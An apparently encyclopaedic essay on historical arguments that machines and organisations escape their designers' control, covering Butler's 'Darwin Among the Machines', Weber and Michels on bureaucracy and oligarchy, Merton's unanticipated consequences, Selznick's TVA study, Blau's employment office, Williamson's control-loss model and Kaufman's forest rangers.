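# Mid-Twentieth-Century Warnings That Machines and Organisations Escape Their Designers' Control

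## What the warnings claim, and their sources before 1940

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. Between about 1936 and 1984, other mathematicians, sociologists and critics of technology made related arguments. Many of them applied these arguments to large organisations too, saying that people set up a ministry, an army or a party for some purpose and later find that it does things they did not foresee and cannot stop. The political theorist Langdon Winner surveyed this literature in the 1970s and named its central thesis "autonomous technology".

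Most of the ideas in these warnings are older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler made the case about machines in 1863, half as a joke, and the German sociologists Max Weber and Robert Michels made it about organisations in the years before the First World War.

### Five ways to lose control

To say that a machine or an organisation has escaped its designers' control can mean any of five things.

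- The designer cannot predict the system. A junk-mail filter that learns from its owner's deletions may one day throw away a letter from the owner's bank, and the programmer could not have known beforehand that it would.
- The designer cannot intervene in time. A forgotten standing order goes on paying a gym every month, and the person who set it up finds out from a bank statement, when the account is already empty.
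- The designer has given the system the wrong purpose. A call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish gets short calls and unsolved problems.
- The designer has come to depend on the system. A driver who has followed a satellite navigator for ten years may dislike its routes and still be unable to cross town without it.
- The people involved face an outcome nobody chose. At a football ground one spectator stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand as well, and soon the whole crowd is on its feet with no better view than before.

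Each of these failures can easily occur without the others. The call centre's pay scheme is quite predictable, and the manager could cancel it at any time. The driver can switch the navigator off at any moment but can no longer manage without it. The football crowd has no designer. So evidence for one failure is seldom evidence for another. A program may behave in ways its author did not expect and still have a working off switch, and an office that nobody can do without may still carry out every order it receives.

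### Feedback, learning machines and automation

Feedback means using the results of past action to adjust the next action. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. This is negative feedback, because the action reduces the deviation that prompted it. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and a faint hum is amplified repeatedly until it becomes a howl.

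Negative feedback can go wrong too. Let *e* be the gap between the room's temperature and the setting, and suppose that each round of heating or cooling removes *k* times the gap, leaving a gap of (1 − *k*)*e*. If *k* is one half, a gap of 4 degrees shrinks to 2 and then to 1. If *k* is 3, a room 4 degrees too cold becomes 8 degrees too hot and then 16 degrees too cold. Each correction is in the right direction but far too large. Late corrections can cause the same kind of swing, which is one reason the speed of a machine and the speed of its supervisor matter so much in the later warnings.

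A learning machine changes its own rules of choice in light of its past results, whereas a thermostat's rule stays fixed. A junk-mail filter, for example, starts with a weight attached to each word and raises the weights of the words in every message its owner deletes. After a year, it sorts mail by a rule that the programmer can read but did not choose, although the programmer wrote the procedure for changing it.

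Engineers at the Ford Motor Company used the new word "automation" in the late 1940s for equipment that moved parts from one machine tool to the next without human handling. Within a few years, writers on industry had extended it to self-regulating control by feedback, and then to electronic computers in factories and offices. The wider sense matters here because it includes machines that take over some decisions, not just physical work.

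### Samuel Butler and the evolution of machines

Butler (1835–1902) spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century, he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving, and in late 1862 he anonymously published a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of its theory in a Christchurch newspaper. He published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius.

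Butler began the letter by noting that machinery, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, had developed far faster than any animal or plant, and he asked where this development was heading. He replaced Darwin's natural selection with selection by human use, in which people keep and improve the machines that serve them and let the others die out. His example was the watch, which had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, had shrunk as it improved, and might one day leave the clock as extinct as the early reptiles. He also expected anyone who studied machines as a naturalist studies animals to find rudimentary organs, useless parts left over from an ancestral design.

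Butler argued that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. Every day, he wrote, more men tended machines, and more devoted their whole careers to improving them. He predicted that people would come to stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. The machines would treat people kindly, because they would still need someone to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, it proved that people's servitude had already begun.

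Each purchase in Butler's story suits the buyer, but together the purchases leave people dependent on machines, a condition that no buyer would have chosen. No machine in the story disobeys anyone, so pointing out that machines do as they are told does not answer Butler.

Butler's argument is weak where it moves from people's dependence on machines to machines' rule over people. He granted that machines relied on people to continue their kind, so the dependence was mutual, and mutual dependence does not show which one rules. His closing challenge has the same gap, since people could not destroy all their wells or wheat fields either, and few would conclude that these rule them.

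Butler expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as he recalled thirty years later in the novel's *Preface to the Revised Edition*. The novel's narrator travels to a country that has abolished its advanced machinery. Several chapters reproduce the "Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its author answers the objection that machines cannot breed by pointing out that red clover needs the bumble-bee to reproduce, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. People may play the bee's part for the steam engine. He also argues that the earth once held no conscious beings, so we can infer little about future machines from the lack of consciousness in present ones. He warns that machines turn from servants into masters by steps too small to notice, until people cannot stop serving them without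 terrible suffering. The treatise convinced the Erewhonians, who destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

A rival Erewhonian author holds that machines are limbs which people keep outside their bodies. In this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, and the growth of machinery is the growth of man. Butler traced this part of the book to a second newspaper article, in which he looked at machines "from a different point of view".

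Samuel Butler said he did not believe that machines would take over. Some reviewers had read the machine chapters of his novel as mockery of evolution, and in *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Darwin, he called the theory that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He had first developed it "for mere fun", and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His intended target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by analogies with the natural world. Samuel Butler had not said so in the novel, partly because it already contained as much heresy as it could bear. He repeated the denial publicly in the *Preface to Second Edition*, where he hinted at the target by mentioning "the specious misuse of analogy" but did not name it.

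Butler's disclaimer calls for some caution. He was apologising to a man he revered, and he had returned to the joke three times in nine years, so he probably valued it for more than its humour. He said the view of machines as limbs led him to a theory of heredity, which he published in 1877 and continued to think quite sound, but he never claimed as much for the view of machines as successors. The safest reading is that he thought the conclusion false but took the questions about dependence seriously. Later readers ignored the irony. Wiener wrote of Butler's "early predictions" and of the catastrophe he had foreseen.

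Two works of fiction brought the theme to a larger public before 1940. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells and depend on a worldwide machine for everything. They have begun to worship it and no longer know how to repair it, and they die when it fails. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", humans hand over their labour and then their soldiering to manufactured workers, who rise against their makers and exterminate them.

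### Weber on why a bureaucracy is hard to dismantle

Butler's argument depends mostly on specialised upkeep, habit, and a population that has forgotten how to manage otherwise, and all of these exist in an office full of clerks. In a debate in Vienna, printed as *Max Weber on Social "Bureaucratization"* (1909), Max Weber (1864–1920) told fellow social reformers that the superiority of the bureaucratic mechanism was as clear as that of machine tools over handwork. He then attacked them for applauding it. Each worker, he said, was becoming a small cog concerned only with becoming a slightly bigger one. He thought this development impossible to alter, and asked what might protect the rest of human life from it. By 1918 he was calling bureaucracy a "living machine", in a passage that the mailing-list post *the machine metaphor* quotes. He warned there that bureaucracy and the lifeless machine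 of the factory were together building the housing of a future enslavement.

In *Bureaucracy*, published after his death, Weber (1921) used the word to mean an organisation with six features. First, rules divide its work into fixed areas of duty and limit the means of compulsion that each official may use. Second, its offices form a hierarchy, in which the higher supervise the lower and a member of the public can appeal upwards. Third, it runs on written files and keeps its premises and money separate from the official's home and purse. Fourth, its officials have expert training. Fifth, the work demands their full capacity, whereas earlier office-holders did it alongside a main occupation. Sixth, officials decide by general rules that a newcomer can learn, instead of granting favours case by case. They also draw a fixed salary and expect a career. Weber found this pattern in firms, churches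 and large parties as much as in the state.

Weber meant this as an ideal type, a pure model to compare with real offices. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopaedia article on the model, critics have called it empirically inaccurate, and scholars of administration would do better to read it as part of a historical work than as a guide to running an office today. The argument that follows therefore concerns what a full bureaucracy would be like, and Weber illustrated it with historical examples rather than counting cases.

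Weber's argument that bureaucracy is permanent appears in the longer text that his chapter of *Theoretical Genealogies* abridges. Officials depend on their office for both their livelihood and their outlook. An individual clerk cannot start or stop the administration, since only those at the top can do that, and shares with every colleague an interest in its survival. The people it governs cannot replace the officials if the work stops, because administration depends on training, a division of labour and long practice. Weber rejected the belief, held by followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin, that burning the files would free everyone. He argued that officials and subjects would keep their habit of obedience even without the files. After a revolt or a military rout, whoever restores order does so by appealing to that habit.

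A bureaucracy is also impersonal, so it will work for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army need only replace the top officials, and it has every reason to keep the rest. Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire, had spent years removing independent statesmen from the ministries and making his colleagues dependent on him. When he resigned, he was surprised that they carried on undismayed, as if someone had merely swapped one figure in the machine for another. Using France as his example, Weber concluded that revolutions creating wholly new forms of authority were giving way to *coups d'état*, in which a new group takes over the existing apparatus.

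Much of this describes dependence on a bureaucracy without any loss of control over it. A bureaucracy that obeys a foreign conqueror as smoothly as it obeyed the last government is hard to abolish but apparently easy to command. Bismarck lost control of what he had built only because it had passed to his successors. Weber had a separate argument, about knowledge, for a failure of control in the stricter sense. The political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or a whole people voting by referendum, is always an amateur facing a trained expert. Officials widen the gap by keeping what they know secret, well beyond fields such as diplomacy and defence where secrecy has a practical use. A minister in that position can issue any order but has trouble judging which orders make sense or what has happened to them.

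Weber declined to say in general how much power this gives officials. He called the normal position of a full bureaucracy "overtowering", but in the same pages he left open whether bureaucratic power was growing in the states where bureaucracy was spreading. He pointed out that being indispensable does not by itself confer power, since slaves were indispensable wherever free men despised work, yet they ruled nowhere. This point weakens the argument of Butler, whose machines go from being needed to being supreme without any step in between, and it weakens Robert Michels's argument even more.

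### Michels and the German Social Democrats

According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), Michels (1876–1936) was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907, and the party was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members. It existed to extend democracy in the state and in the economy. Michels thought that if even this party came under the rule of its own officials, the cause must lie in organisation itself. Weber was among the main influences on him, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Michels, Robert*.

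Michels published *Political Parties* in 1911. *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of the book, starts from the weakness of the single worker, who can resist an employer only by combining with others. Large groups of workers cannot govern themselves directly, because ten thousand people cannot meet whenever a decision is due, or all hear a speaker when they do. So they send delegates, whom they control closely at first. The Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, opened the accounts to every member, and let nobody negotiate over wages without a written mandate signed by every member. Some early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

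Such devices fail as the work gets harder. Wage bargaining, labour law and parliamentary committees require skilled people, whom the organisation has to train, pay and keep. The German party opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of the 141 students Michels counted for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour, some of them resentful. About seven in ten were or became professionals. Meanwhile, the members lose the means of checking the officials. They receive only summary reports, they have their own jobs to do, and most stay away from meetings. Michels put enrolled membership at between a tenth and a thirtieth of the party's voters, and regular attendance at meetings much lower.

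Once in place, leaders protect their position. In a number of German localities they took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the members at the meeting seldom noticed. When young socialists started their own movement, the older men took charge of it through a committee that gave the party executive, the trade unions and the youth four seats each, so the young were outnumbered two to one. Leaders also responded to criticism by offering to resign. In May 1906, after a quarrel with the rank and file over the general strike, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian chamber resigned their seats, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels summarised the pattern as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", which later writers call the iron law of oligarchy. Oligarchy also changes the party's aims, because people whose living depends on the organisation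 become careful not to endanger it, and even the most revolutionary party begins to act conservatively.

Michels documented the rise of a paid profession inside the labour movement with figures, names and dates. His evidence that this profession ruled against the members' wishes is weaker, because it consists of episodes he selected, and most of these allow another reading. For example, Italian voters may have re-elected their deputies because they agreed with them about the strike. Those voters were also a different and larger group than the party members who had objected.

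Some of Michels's explanations would also fit any outcome. In 1905 miners in the Ruhr struck against the wishes of their union leaders, which looks like an exception to his law. Michels attributed the strike to a misunderstanding, saying the leaders had threatened the employers with one for so long that the men believed they had approval. When leaders give way to the members, he says they are only pretending to submit, in order to outmanoeuvre younger rivals. If both kinds of case can be explained this way, it is hard to say what would count as evidence that a party controlled its leaders.

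The party Michels chose to study is also a doubtful guide to parties that win office. Nettl (1965), in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, described it as an unusual, self-contained body with a mass following and no share in power. Its officials had no government posts to move into, and its members had no ministers to hold to account. Michels himself suggested a rival cause when he blamed German deference on the Prussian drill sergeant. He maintained that the tendency existed in every country and varied only in strength, but German evidence alone cannot separate the effect of organisation from the effect of German habits. Jacobin accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional functionaries, but judges his "law" seriously flawed.

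Whether Michels is right also depends largely on what "democracy" means. If it means that the members govern, his argument from numbers is close to conclusive, and it requires no conspiracy and hardly any psychology. If it means that leaders do roughly what the members want and lose their posts when they do not, the argument from numbers proves nothing, and testing the claim would require comparing decisions with members' wishes across many organisations. Michels conceded part of this when he wrote that a party that cannot do without leaders can at least change them. He also expected better education to strengthen the members' position. He still thought democracy the least of evils, and ended by comparing democratic movements to successive waves that break on the same shoal and keep coming.

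Michels held that a leader's chief source of power is being indispensable, an inference Weber rejected. Both cited Bismarck. Michels used him to show how well the threat of resignation works, because the old emperor, afraid of chaos, gave in each time Bismarck offered to resign. Weber pointed out that when Bismarck finally left, the ministries carried on almost unchanged. Followers may keep a leader because nobody else could do the work, or only because nobody has dared to find out whether someone else could. Oligarchy is a law of organisation only in the first case. It is hard to tell from Michels's examples of the resignation threat which case applies, since nearly all the leaders in them stayed or came straight back.

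## Studies of bureaucracies that defeat their founders' purposes, 1936–1967

Weber and Michels drew general conclusions about large organisations from history and from episodes they had picked themselves. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1910–2003) started by asking the narrower question of why people's deliberate acts so often have results they did not expect. Three of his students at Columbia University, Philip Selznick, Alvin Gouldner and Peter Blau, then spent long enough inside particular organisations to see what people there did each day.

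### Merton on unanticipated consequences

Merton (1936), in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gave five reasons why an act can have results that nobody foresaw. One is ignorance, since people seldom know everything that bears on a decision. Finding out takes time and effort they need for other things, so it is often sensible to act on partial knowledge. Another is error, because people may misread the present situation, predict wrongly, choose the wrong plan or carry it out badly. Merton thought habit was a common cause of error, because people assume that what worked before will still work when conditions have changed.

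Merton called his third source of unanticipated consequences the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that someone wants the direct result of an act so badly that they do not think about its other results. He distinguished this from ignorance because such a person could have known better. People may also act because their basic values require it, whatever the consequences. In an example Merton took from Weber, ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little as a religious duty, and the wealth they built up eroded their asceticism. Lastly, a public prediction can change the behaviour it is about. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer, and socialists who spread the forecast helped to organise the trade unions that kept it from coming true.

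Of the causes Merton lists, only ignorance limits foresight in a way that no amount of care could overcome, and only some ignorance does so. The list therefore explains why surprises are common, but gives no reason to think that people cannot control what they set up. Merton also said that an unforeseen result need not be bad.

Merton warned of two problems of method that apply to every study below. It is hard to show that a particular act caused a particular result when much else was going on, and hard to establish what people originally intended, because they revise their account of it afterwards. He gave the example of a rider who was thrown by his horse and explained that he was simply dismounting.

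### How a rule becomes an end

The 1936 article was about single acts. Four years later, in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, Merton described a process that produces unwanted results in an organisation day after day, with nobody making a fresh mistake. He argued as follows:

1. A bureaucracy works only if its officials respond reliably, so it demands strict observance of the rules.
2. To be sure of getting enough discipline, it instils more than the work requires. Merton compared this to the safety margin an engineer adds to the supports of a bridge.
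3. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake and lose sight of what the rules were for. This is goal displacement, in which a means becomes an end.
4. When a case comes up that the authors of the rules had not imagined, the officials apply the rules anyway, and the purpose suffers.

The same training that makes the office efficient in ordinary cases thus makes it inefficient in unusual ones. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American naturalisation law required a period of continuous residence, and officials held that Balchen had interrupted his by going to Antarctica. The expedition was American, but the naturalisation bureau would not treat the expedition's base as American soil, because that meant taking a position on an international question outside the bureau's powers.

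Merton thought that career structure added to the effect. Officials who expect a pension and promotion by seniority have good reason to avoid risks, and colleagues who share a career defend one another against outsiders. Members of the public feel that their own cases are special, but officials are trained to see cases as categories, so the public finds them arrogant.

The argument is plausible, but Merton illustrated it without testing it. The Balchen case, which came from a newspaper story, shows that officials can follow a rule to an absurd result. It does not show how often they do, or whether an office that let its staff make exceptions would do better overall, since a clerk who could waive the residence rule for a famous aviator could also waive it for a friend. Merton ended by calling for field research on these questions.

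### The Tennessee Valley Authority and its local allies

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is the best known of the resulting studies. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to control floods, improve navigation, and produce electricity and fertiliser in a poor river basin across seven southern states. Selznick worked there in 1942 and 1943, interviewing officials and reading the agency's files.

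The Authority's leaders professed a "grass-roots" doctrine that a federal agency should work through existing local institutions. For the farm programme, these were the land-grant colleges (state agricultural colleges) and their county agents, who advised farmers. The Authority had the colleges run its fertiliser trials and choose which farmers took part.

The colleges' agents were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence, and the programme mainly benefited those farmers. The colleges for Black students had almost no part in it. Inside the Authority, the agricultural staff acted as spokesmen for the colleges. They opposed the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that helped tenants and poor farmers, and resisted the work of the federal Soil Conservation Service in the valley. An agency of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's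 programme of economic reform, was therefore helping to block other parts of the New Deal. The Authority had also planned at first to buy a wide belt of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public use. Under pressure from the agricultural staff, it bought as little as it could, which left the improved shoreline in private hands.

Selznick used the term cooptation for what happens when an organisation under threat brings outsiders into its policy-making so that they will stop threatening it. He distinguished formal from informal cooptation, and Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, think later scholars have made too little of the distinction. Formal cooptation gives outsiders titles, committee seats and some administrative work, which makes the organisation look open but seldom gives them any power. When an organisation does share power, it does so informally,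 because admitting it would look improper. In the Tennessee Valley, ordinary farmers had associations and meetings, while the colleges had real influence over policy that did not appear on any organisation chart.

Whether the founders lost control here is less clear than it first seems, because the directors chose the alliance and benefited from it. The colleges and the Farm Bureau defended the Authority in Congress while it built its dams and power lines, so one could say that the directors made concessions on farm policy to protect their electricity programme. Selznick's stronger evidence concerns what came later. The directors had not set out to fight the agency for poor farmers, but they ended up doing so because they could no longer risk offending their allies.

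The Authority's founders may not have shared a single purpose. In *Power Plays*, Colignon traced the agency's history from its origins as a First World War munitions plant. He explained its development by conflict among people with different ideologies and interests, and by the manoeuvres of a network of policy-makers. If the founders disagreed from the start, some of what looks like a departure from the agency's original purpose was one group of founders losing to another.

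On either reading, particular people steered the Authority, so Selznick's case is a poor parallel for a machine that runs on by itself. Power passed from the directors to identifiable outsiders who knew what they wanted, and the founders could in principle have taken it back through a political fight. Hinings and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the case, that organisations are tools which interest groups can hijack.

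### Counting interviews at an employment agency

The clearest illustration of Merton's idea of goal displacement came from an office where the rule was a numerical measure. In *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, first published in 1955 and later revised, Blau (1973) reported on two government agencies he had observed at length. One was a state employment office, whose officials interviewed unemployed people and tried to match them with vacancies employers had phoned in.

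At first the office judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. An interviewer who searched the files for a suitable job held fewer interviews than a colleague who sent the client away after a few minutes, so the measure rewarded interviewers for doing less to find clients jobs. A new department head noticed this and introduced a fuller set of statistics, including the number of clients an interviewer referred to jobs, the number employers hired, and the ratio of each to the number of interviews.

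The new figures led interviewers to put much more effort into placing people, as intended, but they also had effects the department head had not wanted. Because vacancies were now valuable, interviewers who took one over the phone hid the slip from colleagues until they had a client of their own to send. Some invented placements. When a worker on a short lay-off was about to return to his old employer anyway, the interviewer would phone the firm, write up the job as a vacancy and "refer" the man to it, which counted as a success.

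Blau then compared two sections of the same department. In one, interviewers competed hard, and those who hoarded the most vacancies made the most placements. In the other, colleagues shared vacancies and disapproved of hoarding. The sharing section filled about two thirds of the vacancies it received, while the competitive one filled a little under 60 per cent. This was a small collective action problem, since competing helped the individual interviewer but made the section as a whole do worse. Blau traced the difference to the supervisors and to job security. The supervisor of the competitive section relied heavily on the figures when rating staff, and several of that section's members were still on probation. Most officials in the sharing section had permanent posts and had trained together when the agency stressed careful counselling.

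This is better evidence than a single case usually provides, because it includes a change over time and a comparison between two sections. The same statistics did more harm in one section than in the other, so the harm depended on how managers used them. But the two sections had only about a dozen interviewers between them, and one unusual person could have shifted the result.

Blau's other agency was a federal office whose agents inspected firms for breaches of business regulations. An agent with a difficult case had orders to consult only the supervisor. The agents disliked showing the supervisor how much they did not know, so they broke the rule and asked one another. Blau concluded that this made their decisions better. Here too officials departed from their superiors' instructions, but this time it served the agency's purpose. Disobeying a rule does not necessarily mean that superiors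 have lost control over the outcome, since the people who made the rule may not have known best.

### Loops in which control produces more control

James March and Herbert Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, redrew these studies as diagrams of cause and effect. In their version of Merton's account, managers who want more control insist on reliable behaviour, so they write standard procedures and check that staff follow them. Staff learn to sort cases into a few categories and to treat everyone in a category alike. This makes their behaviour reliable but also rigid, and clients with unusual cases complain. Officials facing complaints want to be able to defend every decision, and the safest defence is that the rules required it. The demand for rules therefore rises, and the sequence repeats with more of them.

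In Selznick's case, the self-reinforcing control measure is delegation. Leaders hand a task to specialists, who get better at it. But each group of specialists also acquires interests and a creed of its own, the groups fight, and their decisions begin to reflect the fight more than the organisation's aims. March and Simon noticed that leaders delegate more whether delegation brings the organisation closer to its goals or takes it further away, in the first case because it works and in the second because they hope better experts will put things right.

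Both diagrams describe positive feedback. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, called this feedback the "vicious circle" of bureaucracy and credited March and Simon with seeing that Merton's analysis implied it. He also questioned the theory, asking why managers stick to rules that do not bring the desired results and why, if every dysfunction leads to more control, offices do not keep getting worse until they collapse.

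If a reform adds ten rules, and each new rule causes enough trouble to bring in half a rule more, the ten rules lead to five, the five to two and a half, and so on, until the office has twenty extra rules in all. If each rule brings in *r* more, the total is 10/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. The office ends up with more rules than anyone planned, but the number levels off. If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. The arrows in March and Simon's diagrams show the direction of each effect but not its strength, so the diagrams are consistent with either outcome. Since most offices do settle, *r* is probably below 1 in most cases.

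Selznick had a different answer, that organisations have ways of limiting the damage, and Crozier thought this was Selznick's most original contribution. The Authority contained its opponents by giving them a share in decisions, and it held its specialists together by spreading a common ideology through all ranks. On this reading, cooptation restrained the loop, but it was also how the directors lost control of the farm programme. Crozier thought the whole school had paid too little attention to power. He wanted to treat an organisation's members as people with their own strategies, who keep a rule going because it gives them something to bargain with. That partly answers his other question, since a rule that fails the public may still suit the clerk it protects and the manager who can offer to waive it.

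### Williamson's model of control loss

None of these accounts requires a tall hierarchy, but in the model that the economist Oliver Williamson built in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the problem comes entirely from the number of levels. Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow without limit. His answer was control loss, the share of a leader's intentions that disappears as orders pass down. He illustrated it with an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people copied a drawing one after another, each seeing only the previous copy, until an owl had turned into a cat.

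Suppose each level carries out a share α of the instruction it receives. If α is 90 per cent and there are six levels below the leader, 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, of the original instruction survives, even though nobody in the chain is lazy or disloyal.

The model then weighs this loss against the gains from size. Suppose that every manager has *s* subordinates and that there are *n* levels, counting the leader. The bottom level has *s*ⁿ⁻¹ workers, but they produce only as much as (α*s*)ⁿ⁻¹ workers who carried out the leader's wishes perfectly. Let *v* be what one such perfect worker would add to revenue after the cost of materials, *w* the wage at the bottom, and β the ratio of each level's pay to the pay of the level below. The wage bill is then close to *w s*ⁿ/(*s* − β), and profit is highest when

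αⁿ⁻¹ = (*w*/*v*) × *s*/(*s* − β) × ln *s*/ln(α*s*).

The left side is the share of the leader's intention that reaches the bottom of the most profitable firm. If labour is cheap compared with what it produces, the right side is small, and it is profitable to build a firm with many levels despite a great deal of lost control. The table assumes that each manager has five subordinates and earns 50% more than they do, and that a perfect worker would add three times the bottom wage.

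| Share each level carries out | Share left after six levels | Most profitable number of levels | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 3.7 | about 70 |
| 90% | 53% | 7.4 | about 30,000 |
| 95% | 74% | 14.8 | over 4 billion |

The last row is absurd, which is a good reason to be careful with the model. Raising α from 90 to 95 per cent changes the ideal firm from a large company to one bigger than the world's labour force, and no study of the time could have measured such a small difference in α.

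The model produces a steady decay because it assumes that every level loses the same share and that the losses always multiply, so a regional manager never restores something that a national manager garbled. It also assumes that no information travels back up, although in practice a leader who gets half of what they asked for will usually hear about it and ask again. Finally, the model counts any departure from the order as waste, even when the departure improves the work, as it did when Blau's inspectors ignored an instruction.

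The economists Calvo and Wellisz later showed that whether hierarchy limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. Control loss may set a limit if employees know when someone is checking on them, but if they cannot tell, they have to work as though someone might be checking at any time, and the height of the hierarchy sets no limit. A later paper, *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, treated the loss at each level as something managers could change. It simulated hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels with mentoring, a second parallel chain of command, and closer ties between each superior and subordinate.

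By contrast, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, dropped two of Williamson's restrictions and let the quality of communication between levels change over time. They conjectured from their simulation that every hierarchy eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. A simulation can show that this follows from certain assumptions about how communication decays, but confirming that communication does decay that way, and that nobody repairs it, requires observing real hierarchies.

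*Transmission Control through Organizational Hierarchy* provides the most direct evidence, from questionnaires that 2,363 people in 215 departments filled in. The study distinguished behaviour control, which means supervising how people work, from output control, which means measuring what they produce. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next and seemed to depend on local conditions. Output control passed down through three levels with relatively little loss. So α, the share of control that survives each level, varies with the type of control. For example, a sales target can reach the bottom of a hierarchy almost intact, while a preferred way of treating customers may not survive one level.

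That finding is in tension with Blau's. Numerical controls survive best as they pass down a hierarchy, but they led the employment officials to hide vacancies and invent placements. A leader may have to choose between an instruction that weakens on its way to subordinates and one that reaches them intact but that they follow too literally.

### Gouldner's charge of fatalism

In *Metaphysical Pathos and the Theory of Bureaucracy* (1955), Alvin Gouldner (1920–1980) argued that his colleagues' theories of bureaucracy conveyed a pessimism and fatalism that their evidence did not justify. He borrowed the phrase "metaphysical pathos" from the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy for the feeling that a theory gives its readers apart from anything it establishes. In a passage that Crozier quotes with approval, Gouldner accused some social scientists of reviving the "dismal science" by calling bureaucracy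 inevitable when they could have told people how to mitigate it.

Gouldner replied to Michels by extending Michels's own image. If waves of oligarchy keep washing away democracy's bridges, he argued, people must keep rebuilding them. The same history would support an "iron law of democracy", and Michels had chosen to look at only half of the cycle. Gouldner similarly complained that Selznick described at length the constraints that frustrate democratic aims but neglected the conditions that help people achieve them.

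Gouldner studied a gypsum plant, with a mine and a factory on one site, where a new manager had replaced an easy-going one and begun to enforce the rules. He found another vicious circle there. Workers learned from the rules the least they could get away with and did only that, so supervisors watched them more closely. The workers resented being watched, and management brought in further impersonal rules to contain the resentment. But the plant also had three kinds of rule, with quite different results. Everyone ignored the smoking ban except when the fire insurance inspector came. Managers and workers both supported the safety rules, and enforcing them took a lot of paperwork but caused little friction. The rules against absence were a means of punishment and caused most of the bad feeling. The miners resisted the new regime far more successfully than the factory workers did, though both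 groups had the same employer.

Gouldner's strongest argument is that bureaucracy would not vary so much within a single small plant if it came from size or technology alone. Crozier found the rest of his case less convincing. He thought Gouldner had accepted on inadequate evidence that rules based on expertise avoid the vicious circle, and had relied too heavily on the change of manager as a cause, since all organisations change managers and they do not all suffer alike.

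The charge of fatalism does not refute any of the theories, since a fatalistic theory may still be correct. But Gouldner did show that his opponents had explained what happened in particular organisations and then concluded, without the necessary comparisons, that it would happen in all of them. The obvious way to settle the question was to look for an organisation that, according to the theories, should have lost control of its staff but had not.

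### The forest rangers who did as headquarters wished

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied the United States Forest Service in *The Forest Ranger* (1960). The Service managed the national forests through nearly 800 districts, each under a ranger who might be hundreds of miles from his superiors. Kaufman listed the forces that ought to have fragmented the agency. Conditions differed from one forest to the next, and rangers had their own opinions. Above all, rangers lived among the loggers and ranchers whose use of the land they regulated, and could easily have adopted their neighbours' views, as the Tennessee Valley Authority's farm staff had.

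Kaufman visited five districts, which he chose for their variety, and compared what the rangers did with what the Service had told them to do. He found that they followed central policy closely, and that departures from it were few and mostly small. He put this down to several practices that reinforced one another:

- A detailed manual settled many decisions in advance, and budgets and work plans tied each ranger's time and money to particular tasks.
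- Rangers kept a daily diary of how they spent their time. Inspectors came regularly, walked the ground, and compared it with the reports. Members of the public could appeal over a ranger's head.
- The Service moved its staff often, so that few stayed long enough to become attached to one community.
- Almost all rangers had degrees in forestry, and the Service promoted from within. New men arrived already sharing its outlook and soon thought of its policies as their own.

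The last two practices made rangers want what headquarters wanted, which inspection could not do. Such a ranger needed no orders for most of his work, and when an order was unclear he guessed its meaning correctly.

In Williamson's terms, the rangers were only three levels below the head of the Service. If each level passed on 90 per cent of the intention it received, about 73 per cent of the leader's intention would have reached them. Kaufman did not measure a percentage, but he described something closer to full compliance, with a great deal of checking of the kind that Williamson's model leaves out.

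Kaufman recognised that, because the Service hired people who agreed with its policies, their conduct does not show whether it could have made them carry out a policy they disliked. His sample was also small, at five of nearly 800 districts. He worried, too, that officials who have absorbed a common view may be slow to notice when it is wrong.

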